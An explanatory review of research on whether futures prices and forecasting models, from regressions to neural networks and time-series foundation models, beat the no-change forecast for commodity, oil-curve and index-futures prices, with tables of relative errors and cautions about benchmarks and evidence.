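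The forecasting performance of futures also changed over time. In Reeve and Vigfusson's eight-year moving windows, futures beat the no-change forecast for oil, copper and corn until the early 2000s. After that, they still beat it for corn but did worse than it for oil and copper for several years. Between 2003 and 2005, traders mistook a lasting increase in the price of oil for a temporary one. Chinn and Coibion found that futures performed worse as forecasts in all the commodity groups after the early 2000s. For crude oil from 2003 to 2012, they found a relative RMSE of 1.00 at three and six months and 1.02 at twelve. This decline helps reconcile their results with those of Alquist and Kilian, whose test gave less weight to the 1990s than to the years of expensive oil, when errors in dollars were larger.

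### When futures and spot prices are far apart

In theory, futures have their largest advantage when their price is far from the spot price, but an average over all months obscures this. Reeve and Vigfusson therefore grouped their forecasts by the ratio of the futures price to the spot price. For twelve-month oil futures, the relative RMSE was 1.00 when the futures price was within 5 percent of spot, 0.84 when it was 5 to 15 percent above, and 0.56 when it was more than 15 percent above. But the relative RMSE was 1.16 when futures were 5 to 15 percent below spot, as they were for much of 2003 to 2005.

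In *Revisiting the Forecasting Potential of Futures Prices*, Haag, Hottman and Tinkham (2026) repeated the exercise at the Federal Reserve with data from 2005 onward. They were responding to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, which caused the largest oil supply shock in history. Oil futures prices rose much less than many people expected, and economists disagreed about whether traders were too optimistic.

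Haag and colleagues covered 12 commodities: two grades of crude oil, natural gas, gasoline, three crops and five metals. On the last trading day of each month, they recorded the prices of contracts maturing in three, six and twelve months (three, six and eight for crops). They used the price of the expiring contract as the spot price and left out months when the futures price was within 5 percent of the spot price. The table gives some of their relative RMSEs and the medians for all commodities and maturities.

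| Contract | Futures at least 15% below spot | 5–15% below | 5–15% above | At least 15% above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brent oil, 12 months | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| WTI oil, 12 months | 0.43 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Gasoline, 12 months | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Natural gas, 12 months | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Corn, 8 months | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.03 | 0.82 |
| Wheat, 3 months | 2.47 | 1.44 | 1.13 | 1.37 |
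| Wheat, 8 months | 0.75 | 0.86 | 1.13 | 0.97 |
| Median, all contracts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.74 |

When futures prices differed from the spot price by at least 15 percent, their typical error was a quarter to a third smaller than that of the no-change forecast. When the difference was between 5 and 15 percent, their error was only 3 or 4 percent smaller. When twelve-month futures for Brent, the main international grade of oil, were far below spot, their error was less than half that of the no-change forecast. Wheat is the main exception. Three-month wheat futures were less accurate than the no-change forecast at every distance from the spot price, and when they were far below it, their error was about two and a half times as large.

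Forecasters can use this rule in practice because they can see the gap between futures and spot prices on the day of the forecast. Haag and colleagues took the 5 and 15 percent thresholds from the 2011 study, so the thresholds could not have been chosen to suit the years after 2010, which make up most of their data.

The table of results covers 12 commodities, three maturities and four ranges, but 53 of its 144 cells are nevertheless empty because the prices were never that far apart. Only 13 of the 60 cells for metals are filled. Of the 91 ratios, 67 are below 1, 3 are equal to 1 after rounding and 21 are above 1, including 8 of the 12 for wheat. These are far from 91 independent results, because related contracts and overlapping forecasts are affected by much of the same news.

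Haag and colleagues do not report significance tests for the ratios or the number of forecasts behind each one. Their data contain only about twenty non-overlapping years, and the most extreme gaps may come from a handful of episodes. A median of 0.70 therefore summarizes those episodes and is a much less certain guide to future ones. It also does not describe the average performance of futures, since including the omitted months, when futures and spot prices were close, would bring the ratios nearer to 1.

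Futures also did well against two other simple forecasts. Their median relative RMSE was between 0.32 and 0.71 in the four ranges against a forecast that extended the latest price trend. Against a forecast that part of the latest price change would reverse, the medians were 0.74, 0.99, 0.98 and 0.86, in the order of the table. The second forecast had an unfair advantage because Haag and colleagues estimated the size of the reversal from the whole period, including the prices to be forecast.

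### Biased forecasts that still win

Haag and colleagues then tested whether the futures prices of energy and crops were unbiased. They regressed the percentage change in the spot price on the percentage gap between futures and spot prices at the start of the period. If futures prices are unbiased, the constant should be 0 and the slope 1, so that a futures price 10 percent above the spot price precedes an average rise of 10 percent in the spot price. They rejected unbiasedness at the 10 percent significance level in 15 of 21 tests.

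Futures can forecast better than the no-change benchmark even after a rejection. As with the Clark–West test, they do so when the slope is above one half, if the constant is zero. For wheat, the constant was zero to two decimals at three and six months, and the slopes were 0.22 and 0.30. Wheat prices moved in the direction futures indicated, but by less than a third as much, so the no-change forecast was more accurate. At eight months the slope was 0.68, and futures were more accurate in three of the four ranges.

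Oil and gasoline futures had the opposite bias. The slope at twelve months was 1.97 for Brent and 2.32 for gasoline, so on average spot prices moved about twice as far as futures indicated. A forecast with this bias can still be much better than a forecast of no change.

Futures prices can forecast better than other methods and still be inaccurate. Haag and colleagues found that for Brent, every method's errors grew as the gap between the futures price and the spot price widened, although the errors of futures grew least. Large gaps tend to appear during wars and shortages, when any forecast is difficult.

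In *Do Commodity Futures Help Forecast Spot Prices?*, Reichsfeld and Roache (2011) studied ten commodities at horizons of up to two years for the IMF. They found that futures were hard to beat out of sample, even though tests on the full data rejected market efficiency. Unlike some other researchers, they found that the accuracy of futures did not depend on the slope of the futures curve (how prices change with maturity). Nor did it depend on whether prices were rising or falling.

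*Oil price expectations in explosive phases* (Kruse-Becher and Letixerant, 2025) found that oil forecasts derived from market prices were only slightly more accurate than the no-change forecast overall, and that the no-change forecast seemed to do better in turbulent periods. Futures could still have a large advantage when they are far from spot, because turbulence and a large gap are different conditions. When a shortage has pushed futures well below spot, they forecast well if the shortage ends as traders expect. If the price keeps climbing, as it did from 2003 to 2005, those futures have larger errors than the no-change forecast. When the gap is large, there is good evidence for using futures to forecast oil and gasoline prices, weaker evidence for other commodities, and evidence against using them for short-term wheat forecasts.

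### How monthly averages weaken the benchmark

Some studies forecast the average price over a month instead of the price on a single day. Economists often prefer averages because a refinery or an airline buys fuel throughout the month. Last month's average, the obvious no-change forecast, is a poor forecast of next month's average even if the daily price follows a random walk.

On the last day of March, the average for March includes prices up to a month old and roughly reflects the price in the middle of the month, while the latest price reflects everything that has happened since. If the daily price follows a random walk, the latest price is the best forecast of every day in April, and therefore of April's average.

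The size of the advantage follows from counting shocks. Let each of n trading days bring an independent shock with variance σ². A shock on the first day of April affects every price in the month, and so moves the average by its full amount. A shock on the last day affects one price, and moves the average by only 1/n of its amount. Added together, the shocks in April give the forecast from the latest price an expected squared error of

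σ² × (n + 1)(2n + 1) / (6n),

or about one third of the variance of a full month's shocks. The forecast from March's average has this error too, and also misses the part of March's shocks that the average does not yet reflect. That adds

σ² × (n − 1)(2n − 1) / (6n),

which is about another third. The latest price therefore has about half the squared error of last month's average. With 21 trading days, the relative RMSE is 0.73, the same 27 percent reduction as for monthly exchange rates. As the number of daily prices in the average grows, the ratio approaches 1/√2, or 0.71, a reduction of 29 percent. None of this requires any skill in forecasting.

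The effect fades at longer horizons because both forecasts miss all the shocks in the intervening months. *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, gives simulated ratios of 0.73 at one month, 0.94 at three, 0.97 at six and 0.99 at twelve. In these simulations, the latest price correctly indicated the direction of next month's average 74 percent of the time.

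Averaging prices over each month creates a correlation between successive changes in the averages, which researchers could also easily mistake for predictability in the market. Holbrook Working showed in 1960 that this correlation is about 0.25 for a random walk. A model given only past averages can use it to achieve an RMSE about 3 percent lower than that of a forecast equal to last month's average.

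The Australian paper shows how much the choice of benchmark can matter. For nominal exchange rates, simple statistical models that used end-of-month or daily prices were significantly more accurate than last month's average in 74 to 80 percent of countries, a result the paper calls "spurious predictability". Against the last daily price, the same forecasts were significantly more accurate in only 3 or 4 percent of countries, fewer than chance would produce at the 5 percent level.

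### A revised record for oil

The same problem had affected research on the real (inflation-adjusted) price of oil, which is usually a monthly average. *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020), a Bank of Canada paper, replaced last month's average with that month's closing price as the benchmark. Forecasting models improved considerably when estimated with closing prices, but so did the benchmark. Only forecasts from oil futures beat it significantly, and only at horizons of more than six months.

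Earlier researchers had often forecast the average oil price from average futures prices. Ellwanger and Snudden (2023), in *Futures Prices are Useful Predictors of the Spot Price of Crude Oil*, instead used end-of-month futures prices and tested them on data up to January 2021. At the one-month horizon, this reduced the mean squared error by 40 percent compared with the no-change forecast from monthly averages, a relative RMSE of 0.77.

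That gain does not show that futures contain information about next month's price. If oil followed a random walk with 21 trading days a month, using only the latest spot price would reduce the squared error by 46 percent. Ellwanger and Snudden attribute the short-term improvement to more recent prices, and using them makes sense for anyone forecasting a monthly average. The improvement does not overturn the results of Alquist and Kilian, who forecast the end-of-month price and compared their forecasts with a no-change forecast from the end of an earlier month.

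Ellwanger and Snudden's results at longer horizons are a more serious challenge. Whenever their test period extended beyond 2014, futures were significantly more accurate than the no-change forecast at horizons of one to five years. Averaging cannot explain this, since it changes the RMSE by only about 1 percent at twelve months and by less at longer horizons. They point out that trading in oil futures grew over the same period, which may have made the prices of long contracts more informative than they were when Alquist and Kilian dismissed them.

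The data at these horizons cover a short period, however. The series for the five-year contract begins in August 2007, so the test contains only two complete, non-overlapping five-year periods. The result also depends on including the years after 2014, when the price of oil had more than halved within months. If futures for later delivery cost less than spot oil before such a fall, they will look accurate afterwards, just as they looked inaccurate after the long rise that ended Alquist and Kilian's sample. Futures may have become better forecasts, or spot prices may simply have fallen when futures were below them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data from several more long swings in the price of oil.

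Later work supports the distinction between short and long horizons. *A Reappraisal of Real-time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil* (Benyo, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2025) repeated an influential 2012 test of forecasting models with the end-of-month benchmark. No model beat the benchmark consistently at short horizons, and only futures did at longer ones. *Carpe diem* (Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden, 2026) put daily prices into models of the average real price. Some of the models' errors fell by almost half compared with existing versions, and for the first time models of this kind outperformed the traditional random walk.

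Kwas and Rubaszek (2021), in *Forecasting Commodity Prices*, concluded instead from the mixed record that forecasters should have to beat more than one benchmark. For nominal prices at short horizons, they recommend using futures prices as a benchmark alongside the no-change forecast. For real prices, they recommend a local projection, a regression that estimates separately for each horizon how far a price tends to return toward its average. In their tests from 2000 to 2021, futures improved on the no-change forecast most for gold and natural gas, while improvement was harder to achieve for copper, wheat and corn.

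Adding futures prices as a benchmark makes sense because they are free, public and need no estimation, so a model that predicts the spot price less accurately than they do has little use as a forecast. The case for local projections is weaker at short horizons because Kwas and Rubaszek tested them on monthly averages, where the conventional no-change forecast is too easy to beat. This problem matters much less at horizons of several years.

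### Moosa's objection

Imad Moosa, a critic of RMSE in exchange-rate research, argues that futures prices have nothing to do with forecasting and should not be compared with the no-change forecast. Moosa's reason is that spot and futures prices respond to the same news at the same time, so it makes no sense to treat one as a forecast and the other as its benchmark. In this view, futures have small errors only because they stay close to the spot price, and they fail to predict turning points. Moosa tested this on crude oil and found that adding a risk premium or a drift did not help predict turning points either.

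This objection has some support, because interest, storage costs and the convenience yield link the futures price to the spot price. Someone who knew all of these could calculate the futures price from the spot price without any opinion about the future. Gold futures prices, which differ from the spot price mostly because of interest, do behave this way. Traders also often use futures as insurance, as Haag and colleagues note, so it is risky to read a futures price as "what the market expects", even when it is the best forecast available.

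A futures price can be a useful forecast even if nobody intended it as one. When it is far below the spot price, it tends to reflect a shortage, and shortages often end, so it can contain information about a later fall in the spot price. Gasoline futures contained such information in both the 1990–2012 and the 2005–2026 samples. Futures prices fail to predict turning points, but that is not a reason to prefer the no-change forecast, which never predicts them either.

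## Forecasting futures prices themselves, maturity by maturity

A trader who holds an oil contract with six months to run may care more about the contract's price tomorrow or next month than about the spot price at expiry. The benchmark is then the contract's current price. Samuelson's theorem implies that this benchmark should be harder to beat than a no-change forecast of the spot price, because only a risk premium or a mistake by traders would make changes in the futures price predictable.

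### A price series for each maturity

Contracts expire, so researchers join many of them into a longer "generic" series. The first generic series follows the contract closest to expiry, the second follows the next closest, and so on. Shortly before the nearest contract expires, every series "rolls", switching to the next contract. *Can the Dynamics of the Term Structure of Petroleum Futures be forecasted?* (Chantziara and Skiadopoulos, 2005) rolls its series seven days before expiry because heavy trading in the last days makes prices erratic.

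A contract's rank by expiry date is only a rough guide to its time to maturity. Horváth, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A functional time series analysis of forward curves derived from commodity futures*, give the example of corn, which has only five delivery months a year. The nearest contract expired on Friday 14 July 2017, and on the following Monday the nearest was the September contract, which had 59 days left.

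Rolling can also create false returns. Suppose the expiring oil contract costs $60 and the next one costs $62, and neither price changes overnight. A series that rolls that night rises by 3.3 percent, although nobody who held either contract made any money. If the series rolls every 21 trading days with a gap of $2, and prices otherwise move by about $1 a day, a model given only the roll dates and the gaps will have a relative RMSE of 0.92. To avoid this, Aragon, Mehra and Wahal (2018), in *Do Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly?*, calculated each return from two successive prices of the same contract.

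Some researchers instead interpolate between contracts to estimate what a contract with exactly 30 or 60 days left would cost. This removes the jumps but changes the benchmark. Write F(t, τ) for the price on date t of a contract with time τ left. After a period h, the contract that then has τ left is the one that has τ + h left today, so without a risk premium

E_t[F(t + h, τ)] = F(t, τ + h).

In the earlier example, where the spot price starts at $60 and returns to $50, the one-month futures price is $59 and the two-month price is $58.10. Traders expect next month's one-month price to be $58.10. A no-change forecast of the one-month series would be $59, and a forecaster could beat it by using today's futures curve, without predicting a change in any contract's price. Over twelve months, the relative RMSE would be 0.80, the same as for the spot price.

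### Why near contracts move more

Samuelson also explained why futures prices should become more volatile as expiry approaches. A temporary supply disruption, such as a frost or a pipeline failure, affects the price for delivery next month much more than the price for delivery next year. If a shock shrinks by 10% each month, a $1 change in the spot price moves a contract with one month left by 90 cents and one with nine months left by 39 cents. Economists call this the Samuelson effect.

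It is easy to see in the petroleum data of Chantziara and Skiadopoulos, which cover WTI and Brent crude oil, heating oil and gasoline from 1993 to 2003. The table gives the standard deviation of daily price changes, in dollars a barrel for crude oil and cents a gallon for heating oil and gasoline.

| Contract | WTI | Brent | Heating oil | Gasoline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.50 | 0.47 | 1.47 | 1.64 |
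| 3rd | 0.41 | 0.39 | 1.16 | 1.21 |
| 5th | 0.35 | 0.34 | 1.02 | 1.07 |
| 7th | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.03 |
| 9th | 0.30 | | 0.88 | |

The average daily change was almost zero, so these figures are also the RMSEs of the no-change forecast. A WTI model with an error of 50 cents for the first contract and 30 cents for the ninth only matches the benchmark at both maturities, so it is no better at forecasting distant contracts than near ones.

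### Petroleum futures from 1993 to 2003

Chantziara and Skiadopoulos asked whether yesterday's movements in the whole futures curve help predict today's change at each maturity. They summarized these movements with principal components, a few uncorrelated combinations of the price changes, each chosen to account for as much of the remaining variation as possible. In each of the four markets, the first component was a shift of all prices together, the second was a change in the curve's slope, and the third was a change in its curvature.

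They then regressed each contract's daily change on the previous day's values of twelve components, three from each market, and kept only the significant ones. The last column of the table shows the relative RMSE that the R² would imply.

| Market | Maturities with a significant predictor | R² | Implied relative RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| WTI | 3 of 9 | 0.4% | 0.998 |
| Brent | 7 of 7 | 1.9–3.0% | 0.985–0.990 |
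| Heating oil | 9 of 9 | 0.3–0.8% | 0.996–0.998 |
| Gasoline | 3 of 7 | 0.2–2.5% | 0.987–0.999 |

These regressions use the full sample, so they make the model look better than it would in actual forecasting. The strongest result is for Brent. Its price tended to rise after a day when WTI had risen more than Brent, and to fall after the opposite, which suggests that the London market was catching up with New York. Even so, the regressions left at least 97 percent of the daily variation in Brent futures unexplained.

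An alternative model predicted each WTI contract from the previous day's changes in all nine. Its R² rose from 0.3 percent for the first contract to 1.9 percent for the ninth. In a sample of this size, nine useless predictors would explain about 0.4 percent of the variation by chance, so the result for the first contract is no better than chance. Thin trading may account for some of the increase with maturity. If the last trade in a distant contract comes before the day's final news, its recorded price won't reflect that news until the next day. Chantziara and Skiadopoulos left out contracts on days when fewer than ten traded, but this may not have removed the whole effect.

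The published version of the study, Chantziara and Skiadopoulos (2008), added out-of-sample forecasts. The principal components had little forecasting power there too, and models based only on past price changes gave similar results.

### VIX futures

The VIX is an index of how much the American share market is likely to fluctuate over the next 30 days, calculated from S&P 500 option prices. It offers an unusually clean test of Samuelson's theorem. The index tends to return to its average after a crisis, so its movements are partly predictable. Arbitrage ties gold and oil futures to the current prices of those commodities, but it cannot tie VIX futures to the current level of the index because traders cannot buy and store the VIX.

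In *Are VIX futures prices predictable?*, Konstantinidi and Skiadopoulos (2011) used several kinds of model to make out-of-sample forecasts of the futures price and of a range in which it should fall. They found only weak statistical evidence of predictability, and no trading strategy based on the forecasts earned an economically significant profit. They concluded that they could not reject the hypothesis that the market is efficient.

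Aragon and colleagues tested the theorem more directly, using the nearest VIX contract from 2004 to 2017. They regressed its returns on the earlier level of the VIX, and on the gap between that level and its past average. If traders had failed to anticipate that the VIX reverts to its average, futures prices would have fallen after the VIX was high. The estimated effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero in daily, weekly and monthly data. The contract's past returns did not predict its later returns either, and futures on a European volatility index gave similar results.

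Nevertheless, VIX futures prices drift downward. The nearest contract lost an average of 4.9 percent a month, because investors pay for protection against stock market turmoil. If monthly returns had a standard deviation of 20 percent, a forecaster who knew only this average loss would have an RMSE 0.97 times that of the no-change forecast. A random walk with drift is therefore the better benchmark for these contracts.

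The same drift can make a trading rule appear to predict prices. Aragon and colleagues tested a rule that bought VIX futures after they had risen over three months and sold them after they had fallen. It earned 2.18 percent a month before trading costs, but like similar rules with other time spans, it bet on a fall most of the time. After they subtracted the average return on VIX futures, the rule lost 0.39 percent a month, and trading costs increased the loss to 0.88 percent. They did find that the gap between the futures price and the index had some predictive power, which they attribute to a risk premium that varies over time.

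### Neural networks and the oil curve

Much stronger results come from Baruník and Malinská (2015), in *Forecasting the term structure of crude oil futures prices with neural networks*. They first fitted a Nelson–Siegel curve, a formula originally designed for bond yields, to each month's WTI futures prices:

p(τ) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) + β₂ × [(1 − e^(−λτ))/(λτ) − e^(−λτ)].

Here p(τ) is the price of a contract with τ days left, and λ sets how quickly the curve flattens. The coefficient β₀ moves all prices equally, β₁ mostly moves prices at short maturities, and β₂ mostly moves those at medium maturities. A small neural network predicted each coefficient from its latest value, and the formula converted the three predictions into prices for 24 maturities, from 30 to 720 days.

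The data began in 1990 and the test period in 2010. The table gives the random walk's RMSE, averaged across all maturities, and the other models' average RMSEs relative to it. The autoregression predicts each coefficient as a linear function of its own latest value, and the vector autoregression uses the latest values of all three coefficients.

| Horizon | Random walk RMSE | Neural network | Autoregression | Vector autoregression |
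|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $4.77 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
| 3 months | $7.95 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| 6 months | $10.14 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| 12 months | $9.84 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 1.17 |

Baruník and Malinská tested the differences in accuracy at each maturity with a model confidence set. This procedure tests whether the models are equally accurate and removes the worst one, repeating until it can no longer reject equality. At a horizon of one month, only the network remained for maturities below 630 days, and at three months this was true for every maturity. At six months, the procedure kept all the models for maturities above 300 days. At twelve months, it removed the random walk at every maturity but kept both the autoregression and the network for the longer ones.

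A ratio of 0.63 means that the network's squared error was 60 percent lower than the random walk's, compared with a reduction of at most 3 percent in the petroleum regressions for daily changes. This result calls for caution, partly because the test period contains only about four non-overlapping years. Oil prices also behaved unusually in those years. The square-root rule implies that the random walk's error should have grown by 41 percent between the six-month and twelve-month horizons, but it fell slightly, as happens when a price keeps returning to the same range. Any model that forecasts a return to an average price will do well in such a period, and the simple autoregression did almost as well as the network at twelve months.

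The benchmark is also weaker than it looks because it assumes that the curve's three coefficients stay the same. It therefore forecasts that the price at each maturity won't change, rather than that the price of each contract won't change. Part of the network's advantage could come from movements that traders had already priced into the curve. Baruník and Malinská could have checked this by, for example, using today's price of the 390-day contract to forecast the 30-day price a year later.

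Bernard, Khalaf and colleagues (2015), in *The Convenience Yield and the Informational Content of the Oil Futures Price*, give some reason to suspect such an effect. They forecast oil futures prices at maturities of one to four months. In weekly data, models that also used the gap between futures and spot prices were often considerably more accurate, especially at longer maturities. In monthly data, the different types of model performed about equally well.

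### Did the neural network's success last?

In *Neural network prediction of crude oil futures using B-splines*, Butler, Kokoszka and colleagues (2021) tested the network again in a series of seven-year periods, using the first four years of each to begin the forecasts. They measured mean absolute error relative to the autoregression. The table gives the range across the 24 maturities for the original network in two of those periods.

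| Horizon | 2005–2012 | 2012–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.00–1.02 | 0.98–1.01 |
| 3 months | 0.94–0.96 | 0.94–1.00 |
| 6 months | 0.73–0.78 | 0.73–0.74 |
| 12 months | 0.39–0.43 | 0.51–0.55 |

In the original study, the network's RMSE at one month was 7 percent lower than the autoregression's, but this gain did not reappear. The gains at six and twelve months did, and the twelve-month gain was even larger, but each seven-year period leaves only three years of forecasts. Butler and colleagues list the random walk among the simple methods they considered, but these ratios use the autoregression, which they judged the best of them. Neither study therefore compared the network with the no-change forecast for actual contracts.

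Butler and colleagues also proposed training the network until it stopped improving and replacing the Nelson–Siegel formula with B-splines, which are more flexible curves made by joining polynomials. Better training usually reduced the error. The benefit of the splines is less clear because the published results contain an inconsistency. When the study compares the splines with the better-trained network at one and three months, it uses the original network's figures for these two periods. Compared with the better-trained network's own figures for 2005–2012, the splines were slightly less accurate at three months.

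### Forecasting the curve as a whole

Functional time-series models treat each day's futures curve as a continuous object and forecast how it will move. *Uncovering predictability in the evolution of the WTI oil futures curve* (Kearney and Shang, 2019) uses one to forecast daily percentage changes in oil futures prices at eleven maturities. Over 500 days from December 2013 to December 2015, its mean absolute error was 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.38 for the principal-components model of Chantziara and Skiadopoulos and 1.39 for a model based on share prices, the dollar and other economic variables. The functional model remained in the model confidence set at every maturity, and it was more accurate than both other models at the 1 percent significance level in Diebold–Mariano tests.

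That makes it slightly better than two models that had little forecasting power themselves. Kearney and Shang's "random walk" predicts that tomorrow's percentage change will equal today's, whereas the no-change forecast predicts a change of zero. In the data used for estimation, the error of their random walk was 1.88 points, compared with 1.29 for the other models, a gap of 46 percent. If daily changes are independent, forecasting each one with the last makes the typical error about 41 percent larger than forecasting zero, so a model with no forecasting power would beat this random walk by roughly as much. The functional model predicted the direction of the change correctly 51.7 percent of the time, which over 500 days is within one standard error of the 50 percent expected from guessing.

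Horváth and colleagues used a proper no-change benchmark, forecasting that tomorrow's curve would be the same as today's. They tested functional models on 24 commodities, using data from 2000 to 2017 and reserving the final third for the test. On average, the no-change forecast was the most accurate. The best functional model's error was 1.0002 times the benchmark's, and the others' errors were between 1.003 and 1.005 times the benchmark's. A Nelson–Siegel model did much worse, with an error 37 percent above the benchmark's. Horváth and colleagues suggest that its three factors cannot capture the complicated shapes of commodity curves. At a horizon of one day, even a small error in fitting today's curve can be large compared with the price change being forecast.

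The best functional model beat the no-change forecast for feeder cattle, lean hogs, WTI crude oil and natural gas on all four error measures. Separate tests had already shown that successive daily changes in those four curves were correlated, which makes the results more credible than if the four markets had been picked only for their low errors. For the livestock contracts, one possible cause of the correlation is the exchange's limit on daily price moves, which can delay part of a change until the next day.

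A model can also be useful for trading without forecasting any single price well. *Exploiting the dynamics of commodity futures curves* (2023) used data on 21 commodities to test strategies that bet on recent movements of the curve continuing for another day. A strategy that traded the slope, buying one maturity and selling another, earned excess returns even after reasonable transaction costs. Predicting such a pattern would barely lower RMSE. In the WTI data for 1993 to 2003, changes in slope accounted for only 2.4 percent of the variation in the curve, so a model that predicted a tenth of the variation in slope would have a relative RMSE of about 0.999.

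### How to read a table of models and maturities

Studies of futures prices usually report results in a table with one row for each model and one column for each maturity. The table below combines the no-change RMSEs for WTI with invented relative RMSEs for four models that make daily forecasts.

| | 1st contract | 2nd | 3rd | 6th | 9th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-change RMSE | $0.50 | $0.45 | $0.41 | $0.33 | $0.30 |
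| Model A | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Model B | 1.004 | 1.002 | 0.970 | 1.003 | 1.001 |
| Model C | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.985 | 0.975 |
| Model D | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

Model A's gain of about half a percent is plausible for a daily forecast. The gain is similar at every maturity, as it should be if the model predicts shifts of the whole curve. A test would need about six years of daily data to have a 50% chance of detecting a gain of this size.

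Model B has a better ratio, but only for the third contract. Since neighboring contracts move almost together, skill at forecasting the third should also help with the second. An isolated success is more likely to come from chance, a wrong price in the data or a badly handled roll.

Model C's advantage grows steadily with maturity. This may reflect a real pattern in the prices of distant contracts, but those contracts are also the least traded, so the first check is whether the gain remains after excluding days with little trading.

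Model D's squared error is more than a quarter lower than the benchmark's at every maturity. Before believing that, a reader should check whether the series contains false returns from rolling between contracts, whether the benchmark is each contract's last price, and whether the model used any information from after the forecast date.

As in the earlier example of twelve oil maturities, the number of columns is a poor measure of the strength of the evidence. If all the contracts are equally correlated and a model makes similar forecasts for each, the number of independent results is roughly one divided by the share of the variation that the first principal component explains. For the nine WTI contracts that share was 97 percent, which gives 1.03 independent results. Even the 32 contracts in all four petroleum markets give only about 1.15, because a single component explained 87 percent of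 their variation. If a model is exactly as accurate as the benchmark, its chance of winning at all nine maturities is 1 in 512 when the results are independent, but about 2 in 5 when each pair of results has a correlation of 0.97.

Repeating a test with different random seeds does not add independent evidence either. *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals* (2026) compared a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, with the no-change forecast for bond yields. The forest was more accurate at every maturity of two years or more. The difference was significant in all ten runs, each with a different seed, at maturities of four years or more, but was not significant at one year or less. This agreement means the result did not depend on a lucky seed, but all ten runs used the same yield history.

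## Machine-learning models against the no-change forecast

The neural network that forecast the oil curve was trained only on oil prices. A time-series foundation model is a neural network trained in advance on a large collection of series, such as electricity use, web traffic and retail sales, so that it can forecast a new series without further training. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) describes two common designs. Chronos, from Amazon, divides the past values of a series by their average size, assigns each to one of a fixed set of bins, and predicts the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. TimesFM, from Google, cuts the series into blocks of consecutive values and predicts the next block.

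A pretrained forecasting model doesn't estimate its coefficients from the price history at hand, so it might avoid the estimation error that makes many correctly specified models less accurate than the no-change forecast. But it may have learned patterns, such as trends and seasonal cycles, that speculative prices don't have.

### A preplanned test on index futures

*Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?* (Upadhyay, 2026) tested five such models (Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex) on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures. Each model received the latest 400 observations and forecast the price change over the next 5, 30, 60 and 120 minutes. Separate experiments used a small version of Kronos, a model pretrained on market data.

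Before running any model, Upadhyay wrote down the dates, measures and pass rules and stored a hash of the plan, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The main test data ran from January 2025 to April 2026 for the S&P and to May 2026 for the Nasdaq. Upadhyay opened the data once, after settling the final rules.

The measure was the relative mean absolute error (MAE), a model's average absolute error divided by that of the no-change forecast. To count as better, a model needed a ratio of 0.995 or less (0.5 percent was the smallest improvement considered meaningful) and a 95 percent confidence interval entirely below 1. If price changes are Gaussian and a model makes the best use of its information, the relative MAE equals the relative root mean squared error, so a ratio of 0.995 corresponds to an R² of about 1 percent.

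Upadhyay also varied the input, giving the models prices, returns, returns divided by recent volatility, or returns on a "volume clock", which ticks each time a set number of contracts has traded. None of the 160 combinations of five models, four inputs, four horizons and two markets beat the no-change forecast.

| Input | Relative MAE |
|---|---|
| Prices | 1.02–1.15 |
| Returns, with or without the volatility adjustment | 1.01–2.07 |
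| Volume clock | 1.07–139 |

All 160 confidence intervals for the ratio lay entirely above 1, and Hansen's test for the best of many models gave a p-value of 1.000 in both markets. In a second set of data, from September and October 2026, all 120 combinations had ratios of at least 1.01. The extreme figures for the volume clock came from running models for hundreds of steps, far beyond the length they were built for, so these figures are weak evidence against using trading volume in general.

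Much of the excess error came from forecasting moves that were too large. If a model's forecasts are unrelated to the outcomes and their standard deviation is s times as large, its relative RMSE is √(1 + s²). Kronos's forecasts were about 1.5 times as dispersed as the actual moves, which would give a relative RMSE of 1.80 if they were unrelated to the outcomes. Its relative MAE for 30-minute Nasdaq forecasts was 1.72 in the earlier data that Upadhyay used for development.

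Upadhyay then rescaled the five models' return-based forecasts, using the scale that best fitted the outcomes in hindsight. The ratios fell to between 0.9965 and 1.002, which still did not meet the threshold. The models also made forecasts of about the same size, with about the same error, when Upadhyay gave the real price moves random directions, so they were evidently reacting to noise.

Training on the market itself helped only partly. A version of Kronos trained from scratch on Nasdaq futures had a ratio of 1.10, or 1.08 after tuning. Fine-tuning the pretrained Kronos model made it worse, with a ratio of 1.99.

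### Measures that made the forecasts look skilled

The correlation between forecast and actual price levels was above 0.9996 for every model and horizon. For 30-minute Nasdaq forecasts, the models scored between 0.99969 and 0.99991, and the no-change forecast scored 0.99991, at least as high as any of them. Forecasts score this high, and look accurate on charts of price levels, because each one starts from the latest price, which is very close to the next.

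A rank correlation within each day was more misleading. Upadhyay ranked a day's forecasts from lowest to highest, ranked the price changes that followed, calculated the correlation between the two rankings and averaged it over all days. Kronos scored 0.188 at 30 minutes, far above the few hundredths usual for price changes. But a simple rule that always predicted the price would move back to the average of the last 400 prices scored 0.348 at 30 minutes and 0.604 at 120 minutes.

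This measure rewards forecasts of mean reversion even when the price is a random walk. Suppose a price starts at 100 and, on each of two fair coin tosses, rises by 1 for heads or falls by 1 for tails. A forecaster who expects the price to revert to some average forecasts a lower move when the price is higher. If the tosses are heads and then tails, the price is 101 before the second toss, so the second forecast is lower than the first, and so is the second move. If they are tails and then heads, the second forecast and the second move are both higher. With two heads or two tails, the moves are equal and cannot be ranked. The forecaster, who cannot predict the tosses, therefore ranks the moves correctly half the time and never incorrectly.

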